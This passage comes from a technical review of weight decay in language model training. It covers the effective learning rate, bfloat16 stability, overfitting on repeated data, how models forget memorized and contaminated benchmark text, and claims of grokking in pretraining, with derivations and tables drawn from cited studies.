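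With fewer training examples, the solution with the smallest parameter norm can differ from the most compact algorithm. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking runs, networks partly lost the general rule when 800 to 1,000 training pairs remained. Storing 800 answers takes about 5,500 bits, while a line of code for the rule takes about 100. If weight decay favoured the shortest program, the networks should have kept the rule. But a transformer has no built-in instruction for modular addition and has to construct the rule from thousands of weights. Weight decay favours a solution that the particular architecture can implement with a small norm, which may be quite different from the shortest program.

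Norm also poorly predicts which of several general rules is the most compact. A rule that uses one frequency has the fewest parts, but it needs much larger weights than a rule that uses several. The maximum-margin solution that Morwani and colleagues derived uses every frequency, so a network that implements it has learned a general rule with many more parts than the task requires.

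## What does weight decay do when a language model sees its data once?

In modular addition, a stored answer keeps lowering the training loss because the same pairs come back at every step. A language model in pretraining learns to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, and it sees most of its training text about once. Developers usually apply weight decay here too, but single-pass training lacks most of the conditions that the efficiency argument relies on.

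### Which premises carry over

The efficiency argument assumes a network that gets every training answer right and can still lower its loss by enlarging its logits. A language model that sees its data once never gets every answer right, because text is only partly predictable. The largest model in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) had 3.4 billion parameters and finished with a loss of about 2.5 on held-out text, which means it typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 8%.

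When the next token is uncertain, the loss has a minimum at finite logits even without weight decay. For example, if one token follows a phrase 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the first token's logit exceeds the second's by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Doubling the logits raises the loss to 0.68.

Memorization is also much less useful, because memorizing one batch of text helps little on the next. In the grokking experiments, the training gradient could rebuild stored answers as decay shrank them, but in a single pass it does little to rebuild them unless a passage recurs. The model predicts each batch before training on it, so its loss on that batch is a fair estimate of its loss on unseen text, and there is no long plateau where training loss is near zero and test loss is high.

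Varma and colleagues expect circuits, efficiency and learning speed to remain useful ideas in realistic settings, but they say efficiency is less well defined there because no circuit gets perfect training accuracy. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and their efficiencies and learning speeds vary widely. These circuits help with different tokens, whereas Theorem D.4 compares circuits that give the same logits. The paper's explanation also requires a gap between memorizing and generalizing circuits. That gap is probably missing in language, because there are many steps in between, such as a stock phrase, a pattern that holds for one verb and a rule that holds for most verbs.

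A weaker version of the argument could still apply. Weight decay shrinks every circuit, so a circuit lasts only if new text keeps producing gradients that strengthen it, and a widely useful rule gets such gradients more often than a rare special case. But then new data would strengthen the rule more even without decay, so it is hard to tell how much decay adds.

### How much decay a run applies

Pretraining also uses a smaller λ than most grokking experiments, typically 0.1 instead of 1. We can compare the total effect by multiplying the learning rate by λ and the number of steps, which gives the number of time constants for which an unused weight decays.

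The table compares Nanda and colleagues' modular addition run with two language models. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained the smallest version of GPT-2. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The last column accounts for the decrease in the learning rate during training.

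| Run | Peak learning rate | λ | Steps | Time constants at peak rate | With schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, to the end of cleanup | 0.001 | 1 | 14,000 | 14 | 14 |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.0006 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 3 | 1.65 |
| Mixture of experts, 932 million parameters | 0.0048 | 0.1 | 374,000 | 180 | about 100 |

An unused weight in the modular addition network shrinks by a factor of about 1.2 million. In the GPT-2 run, it keeps 19% of its starting size, so decay alone would leave much of any circuit the model no longer uses in place. Decay in the GPT-2 run therefore looks too weak for a cleanup phase, but the third row shows that this is not true of pretraining in general.

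*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) does the same calculation step by step, multiplying the factors (1 − ηλ) from any point in training to the end. In a model of GPT-2's size, part of the random initialization remained at the end. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, weight decay removed almost all of the direct contribution of updates from the first 40% of training. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming a λ of 0.1.

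These figures are only illustrative because they describe a weight that receives no gradient. Many large runs apply enough decay to erase an unused circuit, but the data and the loss determine whether a circuit becomes unused.

### Lower training loss without a generalization gap

D'Angelo and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-2's training and validation loss was close to zero even without weight decay. If weight decay mainly stopped language models from memorizing, a model trained without it should do noticeably better on its training text than on new text. They trained GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 50,000 steps with 256 sequences of 256 tokens in each step. That is about 3.3 billion tokens, or 26 for each parameter.

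Decay still helped, giving a lower final training loss at λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 than at zero. A method that only restrains fitting would be expected to raise the training loss. The developers of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla had seen a similar effect. According to D'Angelo and colleagues, decay lowered Chinchilla's training loss by about 0.02, and the advantage appeared only after roughly 80% of training.

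An experiment on images shows how the role of weight decay changes with the number of passes over the data. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a classifier for 5 million steps on datasets of 10,000 to 5 million images, so the number of passes ranged from 500 down to one. Weight decay reduced test error at both ends of the range. With one pass there was no generalization gap, so decay could not have helped by closing it.

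### The effective learning rate

D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the effective learning rate, the size of a step relative to the weights. They derive it for sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. If s is the list of signs, one step with weight decay is

w_new = (1 − ηλ)w − ηs

Now divide both sides by (1 − ηλ)‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, and write ŵ for w/‖w‖, the direction of the weights:

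w_new / ((1 − ηλ)‖w‖) = ŵ − [η / ((1 − ηλ)‖w‖)] s

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a direction, so the right-hand side shows how far the step turns the weights. In the GPT-2 run, ηλ is at most 0.00006, so the factor (1 − ηλ) hardly matters and the turn depends on η/‖w‖. A network with a norm of 100 and a learning rate of 0.0006 turns as far in one step as a network with a norm of 50 and a learning rate of 0.0003, provided their gradients have the same signs.

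Without weight decay, the weight norm tends to grow even when larger logits don't help. If a step of length d is perpendicular to the weights, the new squared norm is ‖w‖² + d² by Pythagoras' theorem. Thousands of such steps increase the norm, which makes the effective learning rate fall faster than the developer planned. Weight decay slows this decline by limiting the growth of the norm.

With enough decay, growth and shrinkage balance. Let u be the optimizer's update before multiplication by the learning rate. A perpendicular step adds η²‖u‖² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². Setting the two equal gives

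η‖u‖ / ‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

At η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, each step moves the weights by about 1.1% of their length. Once a network has reached this balance, λ affects how fast its weights turn in much the same way as the learning rate does. Real steps are not exactly perpendicular to the weights, and a short run may never reach the balance.

The derivation assumes that the signs of the gradients depend only on the direction of the weights. That would hold in a scale-invariant network, but transformers are only partly scale invariant, so D'Angelo and colleagues tested the idea directly. They recorded the effective learning rate of runs with λ = 0.1 and 0.3, then trained models without decay and raised the ordinary learning rate to match it. The loss followed the same curve as in the runs with decay throughout training. When they instead matched η/‖w‖², which is the appropriate ratio for plain gradient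 descent, the runs diverged very early.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested the match more precisely and on more models. They used very different learning rates and norms but kept the ratio between the two the same at every step. Across 26 comparisons, with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and three optimizers, the median difference between matched loss curves was 0.0025. Changing only the random initial weights of one model moved its loss curve by more, 0.011. A model without decay matched one with λ = 0.1 to within 0.0048 on average.

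Scale invariance alone does not explain the close match. When Liu and colleagues made one model more nearly scale invariant by fixing the adjustable multipliers in its normalization layers, the error rose from 0.0052 to 0.0184, and they cannot fully explain why. They also limit their claim to the loss, because two models with the same loss curve can differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on other tasks. The matched runs show that decay's effect on the loss does not require a separate preference for small weights, but not that models trained with and without decay contain the same circuits.

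### Why the benefit arrives late

In these experiments, the model with weight decay often has the higher loss for most of training and overtakes the other model near the end. D'Angelo and colleagues explain the delay with a standard bound from the theory of linear regression. With learning rate η, the error above the best possible value after t steps is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²

w₀ is the starting point, w* is the best solution, μ measures the curvature of the loss, and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. A higher learning rate makes the first term shrink faster but raises the second.

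Suppose μ = 1, the squared starting distance is 100, and σ² = 1,000. After 5,000 steps, a run with a learning rate of 0.002 has a first term of 0.005 and a noise term of 2. A run with a learning rate of 0.001 has a first term of 0.67 and a noise term of 1. At this point the slower run looks better, with a total of 1.67 against about 2. If both learning rates are then lowered until most of the noise is gone, the totals fall to roughly 0.005 for the faster run and 0.67 for the slower one.

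In a language model that sees its data once, weight decay acts like a higher learning rate. The model makes more progress early on, but noise hides this progress until the learning rate falls. D'Angelo and colleagues found direct signs of this when they took models from the middle of training and continued training them with a tiny learning rate. A model that started this extra training with a higher loss than another could finish with a lower one.

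On this account, a smaller norm helps only when it produces a better effective learning rate, and late in training a larger norm can be better. Liu and colleagues made the norm follow that of a run with λ = 0.3 early in training, then grow faster than it had in that run. The final loss was lower than with ordinary decay.

Apte reached a similar result by weakening decay as the learning rate falls. In the balance described above, the norm is proportional to √(η/λ). If the learning rate drops to a tenth of its peak and λ stays constant, the norm shrinks by a factor of about 3.2, so the relative step falls by only the same factor. If λ drops in proportion to the learning rate, the norm stays the same and the relative step falls by the full factor of ten. Apte's 932-million-parameter model needed 264,000 steps with this rule to reach a loss that took 374,000 steps with constant decay. If decay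 helped by making the final weights small, we would not expect either result.

### Keeping low-precision training stable

Matching the effective learning rate reproduced the effect of weight decay in float32, but when D'Angelo and colleagues used bfloat16, the matched models without decay diverged partway through training. Bfloat16 is common in language model training and takes less memory and compute than float32, but it is far less precise, with only 7 binary digits for the fraction.

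They examined the problem more closely using sequences of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001. Without weight decay, all three bfloat16 runs diverged late in training and did not recover, while float32 training was stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 prevented the divergence but slowed learning. Keeping the higher rate and adding weight decay gave stable training and a lower final loss.

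*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way large weights could cause such trouble. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can store only whole numbers. If growing weights push the logits, the values entering a softmax, into that range, rounding can erase a difference of 0.4 between two of them. This resembles the softmax collapse in grokking, but it comes from the size of the logits themselves and can happen even if the language model hasn't fitted its training data.

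Weight decay does not always make training more stable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) links some sudden jumps in the loss to combining normalization layers with weight decay. Its experiments include a language model trained for one pass over 100 billion tokens with λ up to 1. The jumps may occur because decay shrinks the weights too far, which raises the effective learning rate and makes each step too large relative to the weights.

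### How much decay works best

The best λ depends on how long a model trains. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models and measured the timescale 1/(ηλ × steps), the fraction of the run over which AdamW effectively averages its updates. This timescale is the reciprocal of the number of time constants in the run at the peak learning rate. Its best value was about 1 at one token per parameter and fell roughly as the inverse square root of tokens per parameter.

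At 20 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly the least compute to reach a given loss, this rule gives a best exposure of about 4.5 time constants. At 140 tokens per parameter it gives about 12, close to the 14 of the modular addition run, although the learning rate in these language models falls to zero, so the true exposure is roughly half the calculated figure. Training the same model on seven times as much text takes seven times as many steps, but the best exposure grows only by a factor of √7, or 2.6. If the learning rate and batch size stay the same, the best λ therefore falls by a factor of 2.6.

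Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found the same trend in versions of two open model families, Llama 2 and OLMo 2. They also fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems and recorded which pretraining λ gave the best results afterwards.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
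| Llama 2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 140 tokens per parameter, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621 but improved the results after fine-tuning. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't measure all of decay's effects. Han and colleagues also found that linear classifiers could more easily identify a text's topic or sentiment from the activations of models trained with stronger decay. This could help with fine-tuning, but it does not show that those models use more general algorithms.

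*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar dependence on training length. In most of its runs with a 124-million-parameter model, a λ of 0.5 beat 0.1 at every training length except the longest, 16.8 billion tokens (about 135 per parameter).

Ni and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, with and without weight decay. They tested ordinary language models and diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order. In a single pass over the data, neither kind benefited from decay, and both converged faster without it, although their parameter norms grew larger. Decay made a large difference to the ordinary model only when they repeated a smaller dataset 96 times.

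The effective learning rate may explain both this result and the seemingly conflicting one from D'Angelo and colleagues. Decay keeps that rate higher, which helps if the original schedule lets it fall too quickly but is useless or harmful if the schedule was already suitable. In both studies, the model without decay made faster early progress, but in the runs of Ni and colleagues, the model with decay never gained a clear advantage. They did not match effective learning rates, so this explanation remains a guess.

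Tuning the weight decay coefficient λ often lowers the loss only slightly. For example, Bergsma and colleagues lowered it from 2.810 to 2.805 for a 111-million-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter. This may help explain why developers rarely seem to tune λ. Han and colleagues describe 0.1 as a kind of default in pretraining runs with public settings, including those of GPT-3, Llama and OLMo 2. Apte notes that since 2025 developers have increasingly replaced AdamW with a newer optimizer, Muon, but that Muon also normally uses a constant λ. Many companies do not publish their settings, so they may train frontier models differently.

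### Decay that stops early

Arefin and colleagues studied the effect of applying weight decay for only part of training. They used the Muon optimizer, which makes all the singular values of each matrix update roughly equal and so keeps the size of the updates nearly constant. In their main experiment, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for 28,000 steps, setting λ to 0.15 for the first 44% of training and to zero afterwards.

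When decay stopped, the model's loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay, so a comparison at that point would have favored the worse schedule. Both models followed the same update rule from then on. The model with early decay slowly caught up, overtook the other 73% of the way through training and finished with a loss 0.0275 lower. Its final loss was also 0.0264 lower than that of the best model with constant decay.

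The timing of weight decay mattered more than the total amount of shrinkage. In models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, decay during the first 10% of training lowered the final loss, but decay of the same strength and duration raised it when it started 60% of the way through.

The delayed improvement after a long period of apparent harm looks a little like grokking, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model read about 29 billion tokens from a set of 100 billion, less than one full pass. It therefore had no fixed training set to fit perfectly, and no store of memorized answers that kept the training loss low while the validation loss stayed high. The temporary decay was strong enough for cleanup. At a learning rate of 0.01, it lasted about 18 time constants, more than the modular addition network received before it had fully generalized.

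The norms suggest a different cause, which is that the treated model took larger steps relative to the size of its weights. When decay stopped, the norms of its weight matrices were only 12–16% of those in the model without decay, and they were still 60–66% as large at the end. Muon's updates have a nearly fixed size, so they changed the smaller weights proportionally more, and this continued long after decay ended.

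Arefin and colleagues tested whether the larger steps were enough to produce the benefit. To remove the difference in norm, they held the weights of 162-million-parameter models at their initial norms while replaying the relative step sizes recorded from earlier runs. Step sizes copied from a run with early decay gave a final loss about 0.022 lower than those copied from a run without decay, compared with a difference of 0.017 between the original runs.

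They then swapped the recorded steps partway through. Using the early-decay steps only after decay had ended produced 0.018 of the 0.022 improvement. Using them only before that point, then returning to ordinary training, produced almost none. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model learned after decay had stopped, rather than from anything decay had removed while it was active.

Keeping λ at 0.1 after the early period made the relative steps even larger, but cut the final improvement from 0.017 to 0.007. Arefin and colleagues do not know why one sequence of step sizes works better than another. They ran most configurations with a single random seed. With AdamW, early decay helped a 162-million-parameter model but not a 405-million-parameter one.

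The delay in these experiments therefore probably has little to do with memorization. Temporary decay may also have erased some memorized text, which validation loss would not show, but the replayed runs reproduced the improvement without shrinking the weights.

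## Does weight decay remove memorized text from language models?

Validation loss measures how well a model predicts new text, so it can't be used to tell whether the model can recite whole passages of its training data. Testing whether weight decay removes memorized text therefore requires other experiments. One approach is to train on a small dataset many times. Memorizing a passage then lowers the training loss on every later pass, a condition that is present in the grokking experiments but not in single-pass training.

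### Training on the same text many times

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on 200 million tokens of web text. At the usual λ of 0.1, too many passes or too many parameters made the validation loss rise. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. They then tuned λ, the learning rate η and the number of passes together. The last column of the table is the product of the first two, which is the fraction of its value that an unused weight loses per step at the peak learning rate.

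| Parameters | Best λ | Learning rate | Passes | ηλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.0032 |

With these settings, larger models did better again. The curve Kim and colleagues fitted to the results gives a loss of about 3.60 at 300 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion.

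The best λ rises with model size, but the rate at which unused weights shrink does not rise steadily, because the two largest models use a lower learning rate. They also make half as many passes, so if the batch size was the same throughout, an unused weight shrinks less over the whole run in the largest model than in the smallest. But the norm at which growth and decay balance is proportional to √(η/λ), which is about 3.5 times smaller for the two largest models than for the smallest. Larger models may therefore need smaller weights more than they need faster erasure, though this assumes that the runs were long enough to reach the balance.

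The usual setting was also too weak for repeated data in other experiments. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that ordinary language models used repeated data better as λ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, and that 0.1 did not prevent overfitting. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens. Its validation loss was 3.88 at λ = 0.1 and 3.42 with much stronger decay.

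Xu and colleagues also retuned the learning rate and the number of passes, so that improvement does not come from decay alone. Their diffusion language model gives a cleaner comparison because they changed only its weight decay. With the stronger decay, its loss fell from 3.60 to 3.48.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, isolated decay more thoroughly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes, and changed λ while holding the other training settings fixed. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of data. Theirs adds a penalty for repetition to the usual terms, and in its simplest form the penalty is

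P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a constant fitted to the runs. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 reduced P by about 70%. For a model with 250 million parameters and 100 million distinct tokens, eight passes have R = 7 and a penalty of 17.5P. With P reduced by 70%, those eight passes cost about as much as three did before. In a wider comparison of λ = 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3, P fell at every increase.

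Stronger decay raised the loss of models trained for a single pass at every compute budget. (Han and colleagues found that a λ of 0.5 to 1 was best for a single pass at 20 tokens per parameter, so this effect probably depends on the learning rate and other settings.) Strong decay therefore helped only when there was enough compute for many passes or a large model. With 250 million distinct tokens and about three times the compute at which the two settings were predicted to perform equally well, the best recipe for λ = 1 reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for λ = 0.1.

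Weight decay hurt during the first pass through the data and helped only when the data was repeated, which suggests that it reduces overfitting. It can also lower the loss by keeping the effective learning rate high, but that benefit should have appeared in the first pass too.

### What a lower validation loss leaves open

A model can overfit less and still retain memorized text. In modular addition, researchers watched a network memorize its training pairs and then lose the memorizing circuit. The comparisons above measure only the final loss of models trained with strong or weak decay from the first step, so strong decay might have removed memorized passages, stopped the model from learning them, or left them in place with less influence on new text.

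An experiment with ensembles shows that the last possibility is realistic. Kim and colleagues trained several models separately and averaged their logits. They estimated that the best members of very large ensembles would train for more passes and with less weight decay than the best single model. This change lowered the estimated loss limit from 3.34 to 3.27. Each member was probably more overfitted, but the members make different errors on new text, and averaging can cancel them. The ensemble's loss fell even though nothing had removed memorized material from its members.

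Strong decay also seems to leave some memorization behind. Xu and colleagues added a second training objective, in which the model predicts the next token after some of the preceding tokens are randomly hidden. In their theoretical model, each passage has a part peculiar to it and a part that follows general patterns. Ordinary training can fit the data by relying almost entirely on the peculiar part, and random hiding makes that part less reliable.

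Adding this objective to strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. The predictions that improved most were often of common words, such as "of" and "and", after unusual text, such as rare names or mixed scripts. A model tied to particular contexts would be expected to do poorly in such cases, but the experiment did not test whether the model could recite less of its training data.

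The benefit of decay also seems to depend on the stage of training. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found no benefit from decay when an already trained model continued pretraining on a small dataset. In the *Replaying* experiments, decay had only a small and noisy effect during fine-tuning.

### Three ways to lose a memory

A language model that has memorized a passage can lose it in at least three ways. First, weight decay shrinks the weights that store the passage if later training does not reinforce them. Second, updates that help with other text can overwrite those weights. Third, a general circuit can take over the memorizing circuit's predictions, and weight decay then removes the memorizing circuit because it is redundant. Of these, Varma and colleagues propose only the third as the mechanism behind grokking.

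The three ways should respond differently to changes in training.

| | Decay of unrefreshed weights | Overwriting by new data | Replacement by a general circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without weight decay | memory stays | memory still fades | replacement slows or stops |
| No new data | memory still fades | fading slows or stops | replacement can continue |
| Predictions of the memorized passage | get worse | get worse | stay good where the general rule applies |
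| Predictions of similar unseen text | may improve slightly | may improve or get worse | improve |

The third row matters most for comparison with grokking. When a network groks modular addition, its accuracy on the training pairs stays at 100% because the general circuit gives the same answers the network had memorized. A language model that can no longer complete a passage it once knew has no other way to produce the text, and no general rule could reproduce a telephone number or a random string.

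(Doshi and colleagues' randomly labelled pairs are a partial exception, but there too the general rule visibly took over, since the networks began to give the correct sums.)

### The gap between training and validation loss

Because a single-pass training curve shows the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it, Han and colleagues measured finished models' average loss on their training text and subtracted it from their loss on validation text. A model that remembered nothing specific about its training text should have a gap of about zero.

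They did this for 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, trained on 20 tokens per parameter with different values of λ. The gap shrank steadily as λ increased. This is direct evidence that decay reduces a model's advantage on text it has seen, even when the model has seen most of it only once.

The validation loss of these models was lowest at λ = 0.6. Above that value it rose while the gap kept shrinking, so the loss on the training text must have risen even faster. Replacement by general circuits cannot easily explain this, since it should improve predictions of unseen text. Decay of stored passages, overwriting and weaker initial learning could each explain it, but the gap alone is not enough to tell which occurred. The gap is also an average over billions of tokens, so it could be small even if the model had memorized a few passages.

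### How fast an old update fades

Researchers can track whether a model retains specific text by inserting known passages into its training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from seven standard benchmarks to test whether exposure to them during pretraining would still give a model an unfair advantage at the end of training.

Their argument about weight decay relies on the fact that each AdamW step multiplies the direct contribution of every earlier update by (1 − ηλ). Less than a fraction ε of an update remains after more than log(1/ε)/(λη) steps, where η is the average learning rate. At an average learning rate of 0.0003, an update shrinks to 1% of its size in about 154,000 steps with λ = 0.1, and in about 15,000 with λ = 1.

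A model may still remember a question after the update that stored it has shrunk to almost nothing, as Bordt and colleagues point out. The old update changed the weights from which all later updates started, so it can influence the final model after its direct contribution has gone. Later gradients might even have rebuilt what it stored. We can therefore use the fraction to predict forgetting, but we need an experiment to test the prediction.

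They tested it on a model with 124 million parameters. They trained the model on 2.5 billion tokens, mixed benchmark questions into the next 2.5 billion, some of them up to 144 times, and then trained on clean text. After 2.5 billion clean tokens, the model still did better on every group of inserted questions than on questions it had never seen. After 12.5 billion, accuracy no longer differed, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

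Bordt and colleagues then continued training the contaminated model with four values of λ. Stronger decay made it forget much faster. They followed the run with the strongest decay for only 120 steps and the run at λ = 0.1 for 62,500. In all four runs, the model's advantage on the inserted questions disappeared faster than the calculated fraction shrank. The model also forgot when they switched weight decay off.

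Forgetting without weight decay must involve overwriting, and overwriting would also explain why forgetting is faster than calculated. In another run that supports this, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions and then trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new text. Forgetting levelled off before the advantage had disappeared, although weight decay was still acting. At ordinary decay strengths, new data therefore seems to cause much of the forgetting.

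The comparison of λ values shows that stronger decay causes faster forgetting, but it does not show that the text was forgotten because the weights storing it shrank. Stronger decay also reduces the overall weight norm, so each new update changes the direction of the weights more. Decay could therefore speed up forgetting by helping new data overwrite the memorized text. An experiment that varied λ while matching the effective learning rate across runs could distinguish between these two explanations.

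There is little sign in these runs that a general circuit replaced the memorized text. In a larger test, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions from four benchmarks, four times each, into the training of OLMo-7B, and average accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps, 87% of that gain had gone, and the scores had moved back towards those of the uncontaminated model. If a general circuit had taken over, the model would have kept answering the questions correctly.

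*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found similar forgetting curves by swapping whole batches of training data for others of the same kind at nine points in a run. The model's loss on a swapped-in batch was low just after training on it, then rose slowly and continuously towards the level of a model that had never trained on that batch.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared an OLMo 2 model trained on an inserted copy of a document with a control that was not. Both then trained on identical data. Between 1,000 and 2,000 updates later, the copy still had 68% of its highest measured effect. That share had dropped to 39% when the researchers looked again at 4,000 to 6,000 updates, and only 19% was left at 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are upper limits because the first measurement came about 500 updates late on average and missed the true peak.

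The forgetting slows over time. At a constant learning rate, weight decay would shrink unrefreshed weights by the same fraction every thousand updates, but the effect fell by roughly 15% per thousand updates between the first two measurements and by about 8% between the last two. The study attributes the decline to overwriting. The comparison with the control rules out that the other model had caught up, but weight decay could still explain part of the decline, since it would also weaken the trace of the copy.

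### Dividing the blame between data and decay

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two directly in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints and public training data, at sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a passage as memorized if the final model, given the passage's first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly.

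Their method splits the update at one training step into parts that come from the passage itself, from the other text in the batch and from weight decay. For each part, the change in the passage's loss is

− (sensitivity) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is the length of the loss gradient for that passage, averaged along the step. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the part of the update that training subtracts from the weights. The loss falls when alignment is positive and rises when it is negative. Weight decay subtracts ηλ times the weights. If scaling the weights up would make the model assign the passage a higher probability, this term has negative alignment, and shrinking the weights makes the model forget the passage slightly.

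Eichin and colleagues compared "recited" passages, which occur more than five times in the training data, with "recollected" ones, which occur at most five times. They also included two control groups of passages the model had not memorized. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the alignment between a passage's gradient and its own update was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected passages and about 0.18 for the controls. The model therefore learned more from a single exposure to the passages it ended up memorizing.

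Recited and recollected passages differed most in how other text affected them. From about step 256, updates from other text tended to raise the loss on recited passages, and this tendency grew until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against these passages, mainly in the lower layers. For recollected passages, the alignment with other text stayed close to zero, and the effect of weight decay faded in the second half of training.

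This suggests why frequent passages must be repeated to stay memorized. Suppose each time the model trains on a passage adds one unit to its memory of it, and other updates remove 10% of that memory before the next repetition. The memory builds up to ten units. If the other updates remove 90% instead, it never gets much above one. Recollected passages can survive without repetition because other updates hardly disturb them.

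Bordt and colleagues found that questions spread evenly through training left a stronger trace at the end than questions concentrated near the end. The upkeep model is too simple to explain this, since it predicts that the latest repetitions should leave the strongest trace. Spaced repetition seems to do more than restore what was lost since the last repetition.

The method can in principle detect both decay and overwriting, and Eichin and colleagues found signs of both. It is less able to measure how much each contributes, because alignment ignores the size of an update. Decay was probably a minor cause of forgetting in these models, since the reconstructed Pythia updates use a λ of only 0.01. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, for example, 130,000 steps at that strength would shrink an unused weight by about a third. The researchers did not vary λ to test decay's effect. They also had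 to simulate the updates from saved checkpoints, without Adam's running average of past gradients, and they examined only 128 passages per model.

Training on other text and weight decay both counteracted memorized passages less in larger models. In the largest models, weight decay slightly favoured these passages on average. If that holds at even greater sizes, ordinary weight decay would become less useful for removing memorized text.

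A negative alignment means only that learning other text makes a passage harder to recall. Eichin and colleagues describe this as the other training data pulling the model towards generalization, but storing unrelated facts in the same weights would have the same effect. To detect a general circuit replacing a memorizing one, researchers would need to identify the general circuit and show that it takes over the predictions, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition using restricted and excluded loss.

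A final experiment shows that training with weight decay had left memorizing weights in place even though they were not essential to the rest of the model. Eichin and colleagues ranked the internal weights of the 1-billion-parameter model by how much they had helped it learn the memorized passages, then set the top 0.002% to zero. The model could no longer reproduce any of the passages, while its loss on the control text changed by less than 0.1.

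## Has delayed generalization been seen in language models?

There is little evidence that a general circuit takes over a language model's predictions when the model forgets memorized text, as happens in grokking. Several groups have looked for such a takeover more directly, in pretraining checkpoints and in transformers trained on simpler tasks. None of their studies does all three things needed to show that circuit efficiency plays a role: identify a memorizing and a generalizing circuit, vary the strength of weight decay, and measure the parameter norm.

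### A mixture-of-experts model trained in nearly one pass

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports grokking in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters that saw most of its training text about once. The study compares ten evenly spaced checkpoints on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry, using 10,000 samples of OLMoE's training text for each.

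Li and colleagues count a sample as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its average loss per token stays below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the samples qualify before the last checkpoint.

This is a weak standard for memorization. In a robustness check on the chemistry samples, Li and colleagues tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 1.5, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 22%, and at 2.0, 14%, which is usually far too low for the model to recite a passage. They also point out that the loss on a sample can settle before the model has trained on it. Low loss on unseen text is normally called generalization, so some of the delay they report may be between two kinds of generalization.

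To find when the model generalized to benchmarks, Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions. They counted a benchmark question as learned from the checkpoint after which the model kept answering it correctly, allowing one later error. They then grouped training samples by when the model memorized them and questions by when it learned them, and matched the groups by text similarity. In four matched pairs from mathematics, benchmark accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples memorized later. They call this "local grokking" because each group of data has its own timing.

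### Shared routes through the experts

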